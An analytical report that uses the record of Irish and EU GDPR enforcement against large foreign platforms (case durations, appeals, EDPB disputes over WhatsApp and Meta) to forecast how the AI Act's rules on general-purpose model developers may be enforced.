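# What the GDPR enforcement record predicts about enforcing AI rules on foreign frontier developers

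## What do the GDPR and the AI Act require of companies outside the EU, and who enforces them?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, has applied since 25 May 2018. It binds many companies that have their headquarters, servers and staff outside Europe. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The companies it binds include frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products.

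National regulators have been enforcing the GDPR against foreign technology companies for more than eight years. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. The GDPR record therefore offers evidence of what happens when the EU applies a digital law, with fines tied to worldwide revenue, to a company on another continent. How well that evidence predicts enforcement of the AI Act depends partly on how similar the two laws are.

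*From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, 2025), a Stanford student working paper that compares how authorities enforce the two laws, describes the GDPR as a fundamental rights law and the AI Act as a product safety law. This difference in purpose affects, among other things, which foreign companies each law covers.

### How each law reaches companies abroad

The GDPR can apply to companies based outside the EU. Under Article 3 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the law's official text, a company with an establishment in the EU, such as a subsidiary, must comply whenever it processes personal data in the context of that establishment's activities, wherever its servers are. A company with no EU establishment must comply when it offers goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

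A company subject to the GDPR needs one of six legal grounds for using personal data, such as consent, a contract, or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. It must respect people's rights to see, correct and erase their data. It must notify the regulator of most data breaches, within 72 hours where feasible, and assess in advance any processing likely to create a high risk.

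Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether the provider is based in the EU or in a third country (current wording reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for payment or free of charge, according to the definitions in SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope*, an online edition of the Act. Placing on the market means first making the model available in the EU. A developer that builds a model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot in Europe has also placed the model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Recital 97 of the Act lists application programming interfaces (APIs) among the ways of placing a model on the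 market, so the rules can also apply to a developer whose model reaches Europeans only through remote calls from other companies' software.

Article 2 of the AI Act reaches further for AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool. In the copy kept by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a clause also covers foreign companies that provide or use a system if people in the EU use its output. The clause does not mention models, so it does not by itself bring a model developer under the model rules. A developer comes under those rules by placing a model on the EU market.

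*Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market and excludes those still in research, development or prototyping. A developer can therefore keep a model outside the rules by never offering it in the EU. The GDPR is harder to avoid, because it applies even to a company that sells nothing in the EU if that company monitors how people there behave.

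Both laws also provide for a local contact. The GDPR's "representative" is a person or firm in the EU that stands in for a foreign company on its legal duties. The AI Act requires non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In the same article, Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, says that "a US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach". She is plainly right about jurisdiction, but having a representative in the EU does not ensure that regulators can collect money or evidence from a company with nothing else there.

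### What developers of general-purpose models must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out in the Act's current wording:

- Keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and what its evaluations found, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.
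- Give downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products, enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders who have opted out of data mining.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

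Providers must also cooperate with the Commission. Those that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights and architecture public are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

The AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean dangers that are specific to the most capable models and could spread at scale and harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the Act, a model is classed as posing systemic risk if it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act presumes that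 a model meets the capability criterion if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

The provider then has the extra duty of notifying the AI Office of the model. Under Article 55 it must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The rest of the article, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

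The AI Act leaves much of this undefined, including what counts as "adequate" cybersecurity or enough mitigation. The EU addresses this with the 2025 Code of Practice, which providers can choose to follow to show compliance. Providers that don't follow the code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The Commission's guidelines fill further gaps. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

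### Who enforces what

Each member state has at least one data protection authority, an independent regulator that enforces the GDPR on its own territory. The law's one-stop-shop spares a company active across Europe from dealing with all of them. The authority in the country of the company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases against it and is its sole point of contact for them. The main establishment is normally the company's place of central administration in the EU, unless another EU office decides why and how the company uses the data.

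For large US platforms, that place has usually been Ireland. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (the Irish Commission) regulates "a lion's share" of US technology companies under the GDPR, according to Zhou. Other authorities can object to its draft decisions, and if they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of all the authorities, settles the dispute.

This arrangement applies only to companies with an EU establishment. A company without one has no lead authority, so each national authority can open its own case.

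Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, restates this and amended the Act in July 2026. It also gives the AI Office sole charge of AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group (with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure) and of systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems.

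The arrangement for systems matters to frontier developers because it gives the AI Office wider powers than it has over models. The Office can inspect business premises, but only in the EU, and can make a company's promises legally binding. It can also fine a company that ignores its orders up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. At the maximum rate, about seven months of delay would add up to 3% of annual turnover. These powers apply, in addition to those over models, to a developer that offers Europeans its own chatbot, but not to one that sells only the underlying model.

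### Powers and fines side by side

| | GDPR | AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | National data protection authorities | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Obtaining evidence | Orders for information, audits, access to data and premises (Article 58) | Requests for information and documents (Article 91); access to the model for evaluation (Article 92) |
| Changing conduct | Warnings, reprimands, orders to comply, bans on processing, erasure, suspension of data transfers abroad (Article 58) | Corrective or risk-reducing measures; restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model (Article 93) |
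| Turnover cap | 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher (Article 83) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |
| Appeals | Courts of the authority's own member state | Court of Justice of the European Union |

The maximum fine under the AI Act is three quarters of the GDPR's for companies of any size. The fixed sums set the maximum only for companies with a worldwide turnover below €500 million, because above that the percentages yield a larger fine. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €4 billion under the GDPR and €3 billion under the AI Act. The GDPR also has a lower tier, 2% or €10 million, for breaches of duties such as data security and record-keeping.

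The AI Act applies the same 3% cap to all fines on model providers. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists refusing to supply information, giving a misleading answer and refusing to open a model for evaluation alongside breaches of the main duties. The shared cap helps a regulator whose evidence is abroad. Officials cannot search an office in San Francisco, but they can fine a developer as heavily for withholding information as for the violation itself, and they can test a model remotely once the developer grants access. Before imposing any fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, hear the reply and find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

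The AI Act's power to have a model withdrawn, which looks like the most severe measure in the table, is formally a request to the provider. The law firm WSGR describes it as a step for serious cases. A provider that ignores the request can be fined, just as a company that disobeys a GDPR order risks a fine of up to 4% of turnover. Enforcement under both laws therefore depends a good deal on whether a foreign company expects to pay.

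The two laws also differ in who can start a case. Under the GDPR, any individual can complain to an authority, have a non-profit organisation do so on their behalf, and go to court if the authority does not handle the complaint. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's formal channel for complaints against developers of general-purpose models is for downstream providers, who are the developers' own customers and may be slow to report a supplier they depend on. This leaves more of the initiative to the Commission.

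### The calendar

The duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that date. For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce them. It collected information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which remain its preferred first step. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine began on 2 August 2026. Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but this extension matters less as developers replace those models.

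The AI Omnibus left all three of these dates alone. It did move others:

- The main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or education, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the date is 2 August 2028.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video, and that were on the market before August 2026, had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output.
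- A new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.

The delays therefore fall on the makers of particular applications, and frontier developers got no extra time for their models.

### The forecasting problem

There are eight and a half years of GDPR cases, but the Commission has been able to issue fines under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models for only four months. Using the GDPR record to forecast enforcement of the AI Act requires knowing what shaped that record. Some of its features come from the law's design, which relies on national enforcers, chooses a lead authority by the location of a company's office, and sends disputes to a board. The AI Act drops that design for general-purpose models, so those features should not recur. Other features come from the companies, which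 are rich, litigate hard, and keep their engineers and money far from Brussels. Those features should carry over whoever enforces the rules.

Zhou attributes the GDPR's enforcement problems mainly to its design. Zhou argues that reliance on national authorities made enforcement inconsistent and inefficient and weakened its power to deter, and that a central AI Office may do better. The argument is convincing on consistency, since a single enforcer has no fellow regulators to contradict it, but less convincing on speed and deterrence. A company can appeal against a Commission decision too, and a Commission fine is no easier to collect in California than an Irish one. Zhou could also compare only the designs, because the AI Office had no enforcement powers at the time.

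Ireland leads most cases against large US platforms under the one-stop-shop, so a long delay could be due to either that system or the difficulty of pursuing a wealthy foreign defendant. Cases where only one of these factors is present help separate them. A company with no EU office has no lead authority, so the one-stop-shop cannot explain why regulators fail to make it pay or change its conduct. When the Commission acts alone against the same US companies under other EU laws, any delay has a cause other than disputes between national regulators.

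## How long do GDPR cases against large platforms take?

Ireland's Data Protection Commission typically takes about three and a half years to decide a GDPR case against a large platform, and its slowest cases have taken almost seven. The main evidence is *Fines*, the Commission's public list of its fines. Most entries have an inquiry number that includes a year and month, such as TikTok's IN-21-9-2, which dates from September 2021.

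The numbers are a good but inexact guide to when an inquiry opened. IN-21-4-2, on a set of Facebook users' data that had appeared online, did open in April 2021, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning Meta Dataset*. But IN-18-11-5, on twelve data breaches at Facebook, began on 11 December 2018, a month later than its number indicates, according to the Data Protection Commission's (2022) decision. The table below uses the stated date where there is one and the inquiry number elsewhere, so some rows may be off by a month or two.

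LinkedIn's entry has no inquiry number, but the Data Protection Commission said when it announced the fine that the inquiry opened on 20 August 2018. The list stops in April 2026, so the table also includes two later decisions, against Google and Tinder.

| Company | Fine | Inquiry opened | Decision | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook dataset) | €265 million | April 2021 | November 2022 | 19 |
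| Twitter | €450,000 | January 2019 | December 2020 | 23 |
| Meta (Instagram) | €405 million | July 2020 | September 2022 | 26 |
| WhatsApp | €225 million | December 2018 | August 2021 | 32 |
| Meta (transatlantic data transfers) | €1.2 billion | August 2020 | May 2023 | 33 |
| Meta (twelve data breaches) | €17 million | December 2018 | March 2022 | 39 |
| TikTok (data transfers to China) | €530 million | September 2021 | April 2025 | 43 |
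| Meta (Facebook and Instagram, two decisions) | €390 million | May 2018 | December 2022 | 55 |
| WhatsApp | €5.5 million | May 2018 | January 2023 | 56 |
| Meta (two inquiries) | €251 million | October 2018 | December 2024 | 74 |
| LinkedIn | €310 million | August 2018 | October 2024 | 74 |
| Google (location data) | €403 million | February 2020 | September 2026 | 79 |
| Tinder | €11 million | January 2020 | October 2026 | 81 |

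The cases in the table took between 19 and 81 months, with a median of 43. The table leaves out two fines, €91 million for Meta and €345 million for TikTok, because their entries have no inquiry number. However long those two cases took, including them would leave the median between 39 and 55 months.

Sources disagree on the date of the Tinder decision. The European Data Protection Board's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines MTCH EUR 11 million* gives 13 November 2026, while The Irish Times' *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court* (2026) gives 13 October. October is more likely, because the newspaper was already reporting the company's court challenge on 16 November. The Tinder case is the longest in the table on either date.

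### Why the median is too low

A case enters the table only when it ends, so the slowest ones are missing. In April 2026 the regulator was still trying to finish its "legacy" cases, including a long-running investigation of Google's advertising data (Newman, 2026, *Irish privacy watchdog seeks to finalize 'legacy' cases in 2026, commissioner says*). The effect is clearest among inquiries that opened in 2018, which account for six rows of the table. Adding Meta's "Hive" case, which had no decision after 94 months, gives a median of 56 months for that group.

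The table is also biased in the other direction, toward longer cases, because every case in it ended in a fine. The Irish list had only 35 entries by April 2026, fewer than five a year since the GDPR took effect. It leaves out complaints that ended in a settlement, which probably took less time. The table therefore covers hard, contested cases and is little help in estimating how long ordinary complaints take.

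The count also leaves out the time between a complaint and the opening of an inquiry, which can be long. Consumer organisations in eight European countries complained about Google's use of location data in November 2018, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU fines Google 403 million euros for location data breach* (2026). The Irish Commission opened its inquiry 15 months later and announced the fine on 21 September 2026. The case took 94 months from complaint to decision.

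The decision covers Google's conduct between May 2018 and February 2020, which was years old by then. According to Duball, in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*, the regulator found that two features, Web & App Activity and Location History, had breached the GDPR's rules on lawfulness and fairness, and that Google could not show that a third, Location Accuracy, complied. It gave Google six months to bring its practices into compliance. Google answered that the case "centres around historical policies that have since been updated" and pointed to changes it had made from 2019 onwards. It had challenged the fine in court by 9 November, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026).

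BEUC, the European consumer group that coordinated the complainants, welcomed the decision but complained that "late enforcement can be as harmful as no enforcement at all". Google's defence that it fixed its settings in 2019 lends some support to that complaint. If it did, the order came when there was little left to correct; otherwise, users waited more than six years for a remedy.

### Irish organisations wait too

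The Irish list also includes 19 fines on Irish organisations, such as universities, banks and public agencies, whose inquiry numbers include a month. These cases allow a rough test of how far the one-stop-shop and the defendant's wealth explain the delays, because they involve mostly local organisations with far smaller legal budgets than a large platform's. Calculated the same way, their median duration is 22 months, about half that of the platform cases.

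Something about platform cases therefore seems to double the time they take. The cause could be consultation with other countries' regulators, a stronger defence, or the harder legal questions that platform cases tend to raise. The comparison cannot separate these causes.

The slowest cases against Irish organizations, however, took nearly as long as the slowest platform cases. The Irish Commission's inquiry into the University of Limerick began in July 2019 and ended 77 months later, in December 2025, with a fine of €98,000. Neither the one-stop-shop nor a rich foreign defendant can explain that delay. Problems within the regulator, such as a backlog or too few staff, are likelier causes. A more recent inquiry, into Ireland's health service, took only 27 months, from May 2024 to August 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Data Protection Commission announces Final Decision*.

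Long cases also occur outside Ireland. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, according to MLex's *Uber’s €825m GDPR fine follows cooperation between Dutch, French privacy watchdogs* (2026). The case began with a complaint that a French human rights group filed in France in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The French authority helped with inspections and evidence, then reviewed the Dutch draft decision. The case took about six years even though the two regulators cooperated.

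### Where the time goes: Meta's Hive case

A cross-border GDPR case starts with a complaint, followed by an inquiry, a draft decision, comments by other authorities, a final decision and possibly an appeal. Some stages can take much longer than others, as they did in the Hive case. The advertising trade site PPC Land reconstructed that case's timeline from the High Court's judgment.

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, the academic Michael Veale asked Facebook for all the data it held on him in Hive, its internal data warehouse. He wanted to know, among other things, whether websites he had visited had shared his browsing data with the company. Facebook refused. It later said that Hive stored its logs by date and not by user, so answering such requests would "greatly exceed the total computer processing power of the Facebook group". Veale complained on 20 July 2018 to the Irish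 Commission, which opened an inquiry within a week.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the inquiry to draft inquiry report | July 2018 to January 2022 | 42 |
| Draft report to final report | January 2022 to August 2023 | 19 |
| Final report to preliminary draft decision | August 2023 to October 2025 | 26 |
| Meta's objections and court challenge | October 2025 to May 2026 | 7 |

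The first and longest gap followed Facebook's main explanation in October 2018 and Veale's reply that November. The file shows little activity from 2019 until mid-2021. PPC Land attributes part of this gap to the Covid-19 pandemic and several changes of lead investigator. Meta took two months to comment on the draft inquiry report, and the regulator took another 17 months to finish it.

In October 2025 the Irish Commission finally sent Meta a preliminary draft decision. It proposed four findings of infringement, a fine of €360 million to €430 million, and orders affecting how Meta answers data requests from all its users. Meta went to the High Court in December, arguing that the regulator had unlawfully turned one man's complaint into an inquiry into the whole company. The court paused the case while it considered the challenge.

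The judge, Siobhán Phelan, rejected every ground of Meta's challenge on 21 May 2026. She found that the regulator's powers "may extend to systemic deficiencies identified during the inquiry", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026). This precedent helps regulators because it lets a single complaint lead to a company-wide order.

The case still had several stages left. The regulator had told the court that Meta was challenging only a "draft of a draft decision", according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026). The regulator could not send a draft to the other European authorities until the court had ruled, and their objections might lead to a formal dispute. A final decision and a further appeal would follow.

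The case was therefore with the regulator alone for 87 of the 94 months, so neither disputes between national authorities nor Meta's lawyers can explain most of the delay. LinkedIn's case followed the same pattern. The Irish Commission sent out its draft decision in July 2024, 71 months after opening the inquiry, and no other authority objected (The Journal, 2024). It issued the final decision three months later.

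In both of these cases, one authority working alone took more than nine tenths of the time, which weakens the argument that the AI Act will be faster because a single body enforces it. Removing the consultation stage would have shortened the LinkedIn case by three months at most. The AI Office's speed will depend more on its staff, its priorities and its willingness to decide with incomplete evidence than on whether it acts alone.

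### The courts add years

The Irish Data Protection Commission cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it and any appeal has ended. Most platforms appeal. Meta alone had nine appeals pending against the Commission in October 2025, according to the High Court's judgment in *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd v Data Protection Commissioner* (2025).

The High Court decided TikTok's appeal fairly quickly, on 3 June 2026, 13 months after the regulator's decision (*Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission*, 2026). The court upheld the €530 million fine but told the regulator to reconsider its order suspending data transfers to China, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*. The part of the decision that would have changed TikTok's conduct therefore went back to the regulator almost five years after the inquiry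 opened.

WhatsApp has been contesting its €225 million fine since 2021. In February 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that the company could challenge the European Data Protection Board's role in that fine before the EU courts, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *WhatsApp can challenge EDPB decision* (2026). The ruling came after four and a half years of litigation and did not decide whether the fine should stand.

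The same question had held up Meta's appeal against its €1.2 billion fine of 2023, which could proceed only after the ruling (Newman, 2026, *Meta’s appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling*). The High Court had also postponed a challenge to the €265 million Facebook dataset fine until an EU court decided a related case (Echo Live, *Meta challenge over €265m fines*). In LinkedIn's appeal, the court has so far decided four preliminary issues (Irish Legal News, *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision*).

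The argument over which court hears a case should not recur under the AI Act, because appeals against Commission fines go straight to the EU courts. But a company that wants to delay payment will have the same incentive to appeal.

### New GDPR deadlines from 2027

The EU has responded to the delays with a second law, the European Parliament and Council's regulation *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025). The two institutions adopted this GDPR procedural regulation on 26 November 2025, according to Pingen (2026), in *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*. It will apply from 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025). For the first time, cross-border GDPR cases will have a timetable:

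- The authority that receives a complaint has six weeks to pass it to the lead authority, which has six weeks to confirm that the case is its own.
- Within three months of confirming this, the lead authority sends the other authorities a summary of the key issues. They normally have four weeks to comment.
- Within 15 months of confirming this, it submits a draft decision. In simple cases it has 12 months.
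- If no authority objects, it adopts the final decision within one month of the end of the objection period.

The shorter deadline will rarely apply to platform cases, since the simple procedure is not meant for cases that affect large numbers of people in several countries. The lead authority can also extend the 15-month deadline once, by up to 12 months, if a case is exceptionally complex. Most cases against large platforms could plausibly qualify for that extension.

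Even with the full extension, the timetable would have required the Irish Commission to send the other authorities a draft in the Hive case by about the end of November 2020. The Commission produced only a preliminary draft, nearly five years later.

A draft decision that misses its deadline is still valid, though, as is the decision that follows from it. Otherwise, a company could escape a fine by dragging out its case. The main pressure on a slow regulator comes from complainants and other authorities. A complainant can take the authority to court for failing to handle the complaint, and the judge must consider whether it missed its deadlines. If the lead authority overruns an extended deadline, another authority that has already warned of a need to act can adopt temporary measures on its own territory.

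The regulation has other gaps:

- Its deadlines for investigations cover only complaints lodged, and inquiries opened, after it starts to apply, so the legacy cases can continue at their old pace.
- The 15-month clock stops while the European Data Protection Board settles a disagreement about the scope of a case.
- The clock starts from a step that follows the receipt of a complaint. It is less clear when it starts for inquiries that a regulator opens on its own initiative, such as those into Google's location data and Tinder.
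- There are no deadlines for the courts. A recital, which explains the law's aims but does not bind, says that companies should preferably challenge procedural steps only together with the final decision. Meta's early lawsuit in the Hive case is the kind of challenge this would discourage.

The regulation also formalises settlement. If a complaint concerns a person's own rights, such as access to data, an authority can close the complaint once it has evidence that the infringement has stopped. The complainant then has four weeks to object. Regulators can reasonably argue that counting only fines undervalues this work, since someone who wants a copy of their data gains more from receiving it in three months than from a fine on the company seven years later. Settlement can fix one person's problem and leave the practice in place for everyone else, so the regulation lets the lead authority pursue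 the same infringement after a complaint has closed.

Figures on complaints should improve, because the Board will have to publish how many complaints people lodge, how many authorities reject, the average length of finished cases, and the number and size of fines. The required statistics don't include early settlements, so it may still be difficult to tell how often a complaint leads to a real change.

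None of these deadlines will bind the AI Office, because the regulation covers only the GDPR.

### Cases and model releases

The Irish Commission already has one inquiry into a frontier developer's model. On 12 September 2024 it began investigating how Google had developed its "foundational AI model", as Fortune (2024) reported. Two years later the inquiry was still open, although the regulator said it was at an advanced stage. Meanwhile, Google released Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 and Gemini 3 in November 2025, on average less than six months apart. At that pace, Google would release about seven generations of models during a case of median length.

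Under the AI Act, the effect of such a delay would depend on the type of case. An order to correct or withdraw a particular model achieves little if the developer retired it years earlier, but a ruling on a continuing practice, such as how the developer documents training or reports serious incidents, would still apply to its current models. Failures to answer a request for information are also quicker to prove than failures to reduce systemic risk, and they carry the same maximum fine. If the AI Office wants timely decisions, it has good reason to start with cases about documentation and missed deadlines and leave disputes about a model's dangers for later.

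## Did disputes between national regulators weaken enforcement, and does the AI Act avoid them?

Disputes between national regulators delayed some of the largest GDPR cases, but in the best-documented ones they led to tougher outcomes. The weakness came from lenient drafts written earlier by the regulator of the country where the companies had their offices. The AI Act avoids these disputes by putting a single enforcer in charge of general-purpose models, but this also removes other regulators' power to correct a weak decision.

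### How regulators settle a disagreement

Articles 60 and 65 of the GDPR set out the steps in a cross-border case:

1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
2. They have four weeks to object. If nobody does, the draft binds them all. An objection counts only if it is "relevant and reasoned": it must dispute whether the company broke the law or whether the proposed measure complies with the GDPR, and must clearly show the risk that the draft poses to people's rights.
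3. The lead authority can accept an objection and circulate a revised draft, which the others have two weeks to examine. If it rejects the objection, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).
4. Once the file is complete, the Board has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority. Its chair can add a second month in complex cases. If the Board still has no decision, it has two more weeks to reach one by simple majority.
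5. The lead authority then has a month to adopt a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

In exceptional cases, Article 66 lets an authority order measures on its own territory for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. If it wants final measures, it can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which takes two weeks, according to the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Board used this power in 2023 against Meta's behavioural advertising, and Meta challenged the decision in court.

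### How WhatsApp's fine rose to €225 million

The EDPB's *Binding decision 1/2021 on the dispute arisen on the draft decision* (2021) documents one dispute from start to finish. The Irish Commission opened the case in December 2018 to examine whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data. It did so after complaints from individuals and a request from the German federal authority.

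WhatsApp's contact feature collected phone numbers from users' address books, including the numbers of people who had never joined WhatsApp. The company converted these numbers into codes through lossy hashing, and the Irish Commission accepted that the codes were anonymous.

The Irish regulator still found serious breaches in its draft, which it sent to the other authorities on 24 December 2020. It concluded that users had received only 59% of the information the law requires and that non-users had received none. It proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million.

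Eight authorities from seven countries objected. The German federal authority called the fine "hardly noticeable for the undertaking" and calculated that it came to at most 11 cents for each of the roughly 450 million people affected. In April 2021 the Irish Commission suggested compromises, but none satisfied everyone. It then declined to follow any of the objections and referred them to the Board, which ruled on 28 July.

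| Issue | Irish position | Board's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed phone numbers of non-users | Anonymous | Personal data, so the breach covers them too |
| General principle of transparency | No finding | Find a breach |
| Explaining the company's "legitimate interests" | No breach | Find a breach |
| Telling users whether they must supply their data | Recommendation only | Find a breach |
| Role of turnover in the fine | Mainly sets the legal maximum | Whole group's turnover can also affect the amount |
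| Several breaches at once | Fine reflects the gravest | Fine reflects them all |
| Time to comply | Six months | Three months |
| Fine | €30–50 million | Higher, with the amount left to the Irish Commission |

The Irish Commission set the fine at €225 million, four and a half times the top of its original range. The added breach of the transparency principle accounted for €90 million, according to Out-Law News. The other €135 million was still far above the original range, partly because the Board had changed how the Irish Commission had to calculate the fine.

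The Board rejected some of the objections, however. Hungary and Italy wanted a finding that WhatsApp had broken the law intentionally, but the Board saw no objective evidence of that. It dismissed Poland's objection to the size of the fine as poorly reasoned. It agreed with the Irish Commission about how serious the breaches were and disagreed mainly about how large the fine should be.

The Board could not rule on two further alleged breaches because the Irish file contained too little evidence. Other regulators can use the procedure to challenge the lead authority's conclusions, but they depend on the evidence it has chosen to collect.

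The dispute took up about eight of the WhatsApp case's 32 months, counting from the draft decision to the final one. It led to a much larger fine and a shorter deadline for WhatsApp to comply.

### The lawsuits against the Board

The Board's intervention also gave WhatsApp another decision to challenge, and the company asked the EU's General Court to annul it. In December 2022 the court refused to hear the case, saying that the Board's decision was only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp could challenge the final Irish decision in a national court.

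The Court of Justice overturned that order on 10 February 2026, in *WhatsApp v EDPB* (C-97/23 P). According to the Court's press release, *GDPR* (2026), the Board's decision affected WhatsApp directly because it was the Board's final position on the disputed points and left the Irish regulator no discretion over them. The case went back to the General Court, which must now consider, among other things, whether WhatsApp broke the law.

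WhatsApp welcomed the ruling and called the Board an "unelected authority", according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026). Its complaint about accountability has some merit, because the Board had decided central parts of the case and, until the ruling, no EU court would hear the company's objections to the Board's decision.

The ruling means disputes between regulators can lead to more litigation, though, because a company can now contest the Board's decision in the EU courts and the resulting fine in national ones. It also seems to allow Meta's pending challenges to other Board decisions to proceed, and may allow lawsuits over the Board's non-binding opinions, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

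The Irish Commission sued the Board too. In December 2022 the Board had overruled three Irish draft decisions that would have let Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp rely on their contracts with users instead of asking for consent. Other authorities had complained that the Irish inquiries were too narrow because they had not examined whether the companies used sensitive data, such as health information or political opinions. The Board ordered the Irish Commission to investigate this and then prepare new draft decisions.

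The Irish Commission issued final decisions that followed the Board's legal findings but refused to carry out the extra investigations. In February 2023 it asked the General Court to annul the part of the Board's decisions requiring them (*Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board*, 2025), arguing that the Board had no power to tell a national regulator what to investigate.

The court dismissed the challenge on 29 January 2025 and ordered the Irish Commission to pay the Board's legal costs, according to The Irish Times' *European court dismisses Irish watchdog’s case against EU data board* (2025). The Board can require a lead authority to investigate further if the authority's draft has gaps or too little analysis, as The Brussels Times' *Personal data* reported. The court saw this power as no threat to national regulators' independence, according to IAPP's *Court upholds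 EDPB's authority after challenge from Ireland's DPC*.

The judgment partly fixes the problem of insufficient evidence that limited the Board in the WhatsApp transparency case. But the remedy is slow, since the original complaints dated from 2018 and the court ruled only in 2025 that the Board could order the missing inquiries.

### Was the Irish regulator too lenient?

Critics blame the one-stop-shop itself. It lets a company influence who regulates it by choosing where to put its European headquarters, a practice known as forum shopping. A country that depends on such companies for jobs and tax revenue may also be reluctant to punish them. Zhou cites the Irish drafts on Meta as evidence that some national regulators applied the same law more leniently than others. Other authorities said that accepting Meta's contract argument would turn the GDPR into a "pro forma instrument".

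There is strong evidence that Ireland's early draft decisions were lenient, but weaker evidence of forum shopping. Google and Facebook put their European headquarters in Dublin years before the GDPR applied, so they can hardly have chosen the city for how its regulator would enforce that law, though the one-stop-shop gave them a reason to stay.

A lead authority can also be lenient for the more ordinary reason that it has to defend the final decision in court. In the WhatsApp dispute, the Irish Commission resisted giving more weight to an earlier Dutch investigation because this would add "an unnecessary element of risk" if the company went to the Irish courts. Authorities that call for a bigger fine don't have to defend the decision there, so they can be bolder.

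Defenders of the system can point out that the Board corrected the weak drafts and that such disputes were rare. Judging by the numbering of its binding decisions, the Board settled nine disputes this way between 2020 and 2023. It settled none in 2024 or 2025, as Mondaq notes, even though one-stop-shop procedures rose from 982 to 1,299. In 2025 those procedures produced 572 final decisions. The Board sees the absence of disputes as progress towards consensus.

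These totals are less reassuring for cases against large platforms. Companies or the Irish Commission have challenged at least seven of the nine dispute decisions in court, and all seven concerned Irish drafts about Meta's services or TikTok. Many of the 572 decisions probably concerned routine complaints that no other regulator had reason to contest. Silence counts as agreement, so we can't tell from the figures which regulators were satisfied with a draft and which had no time to read it.

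The decisions the Irish Commission now proposes without the Board's intervention are a better test. It fined TikTok €530 million in April 2025 without needing a binding decision from the Board, and the fine was more than ten times the highest figure in its first WhatsApp draft. No authority objected to its draft against LinkedIn in 2024 either. The comparison is rough because the companies and breaches differ, but it suggests that the Irish Commission changed its approach after the Board repeatedly overruled it.

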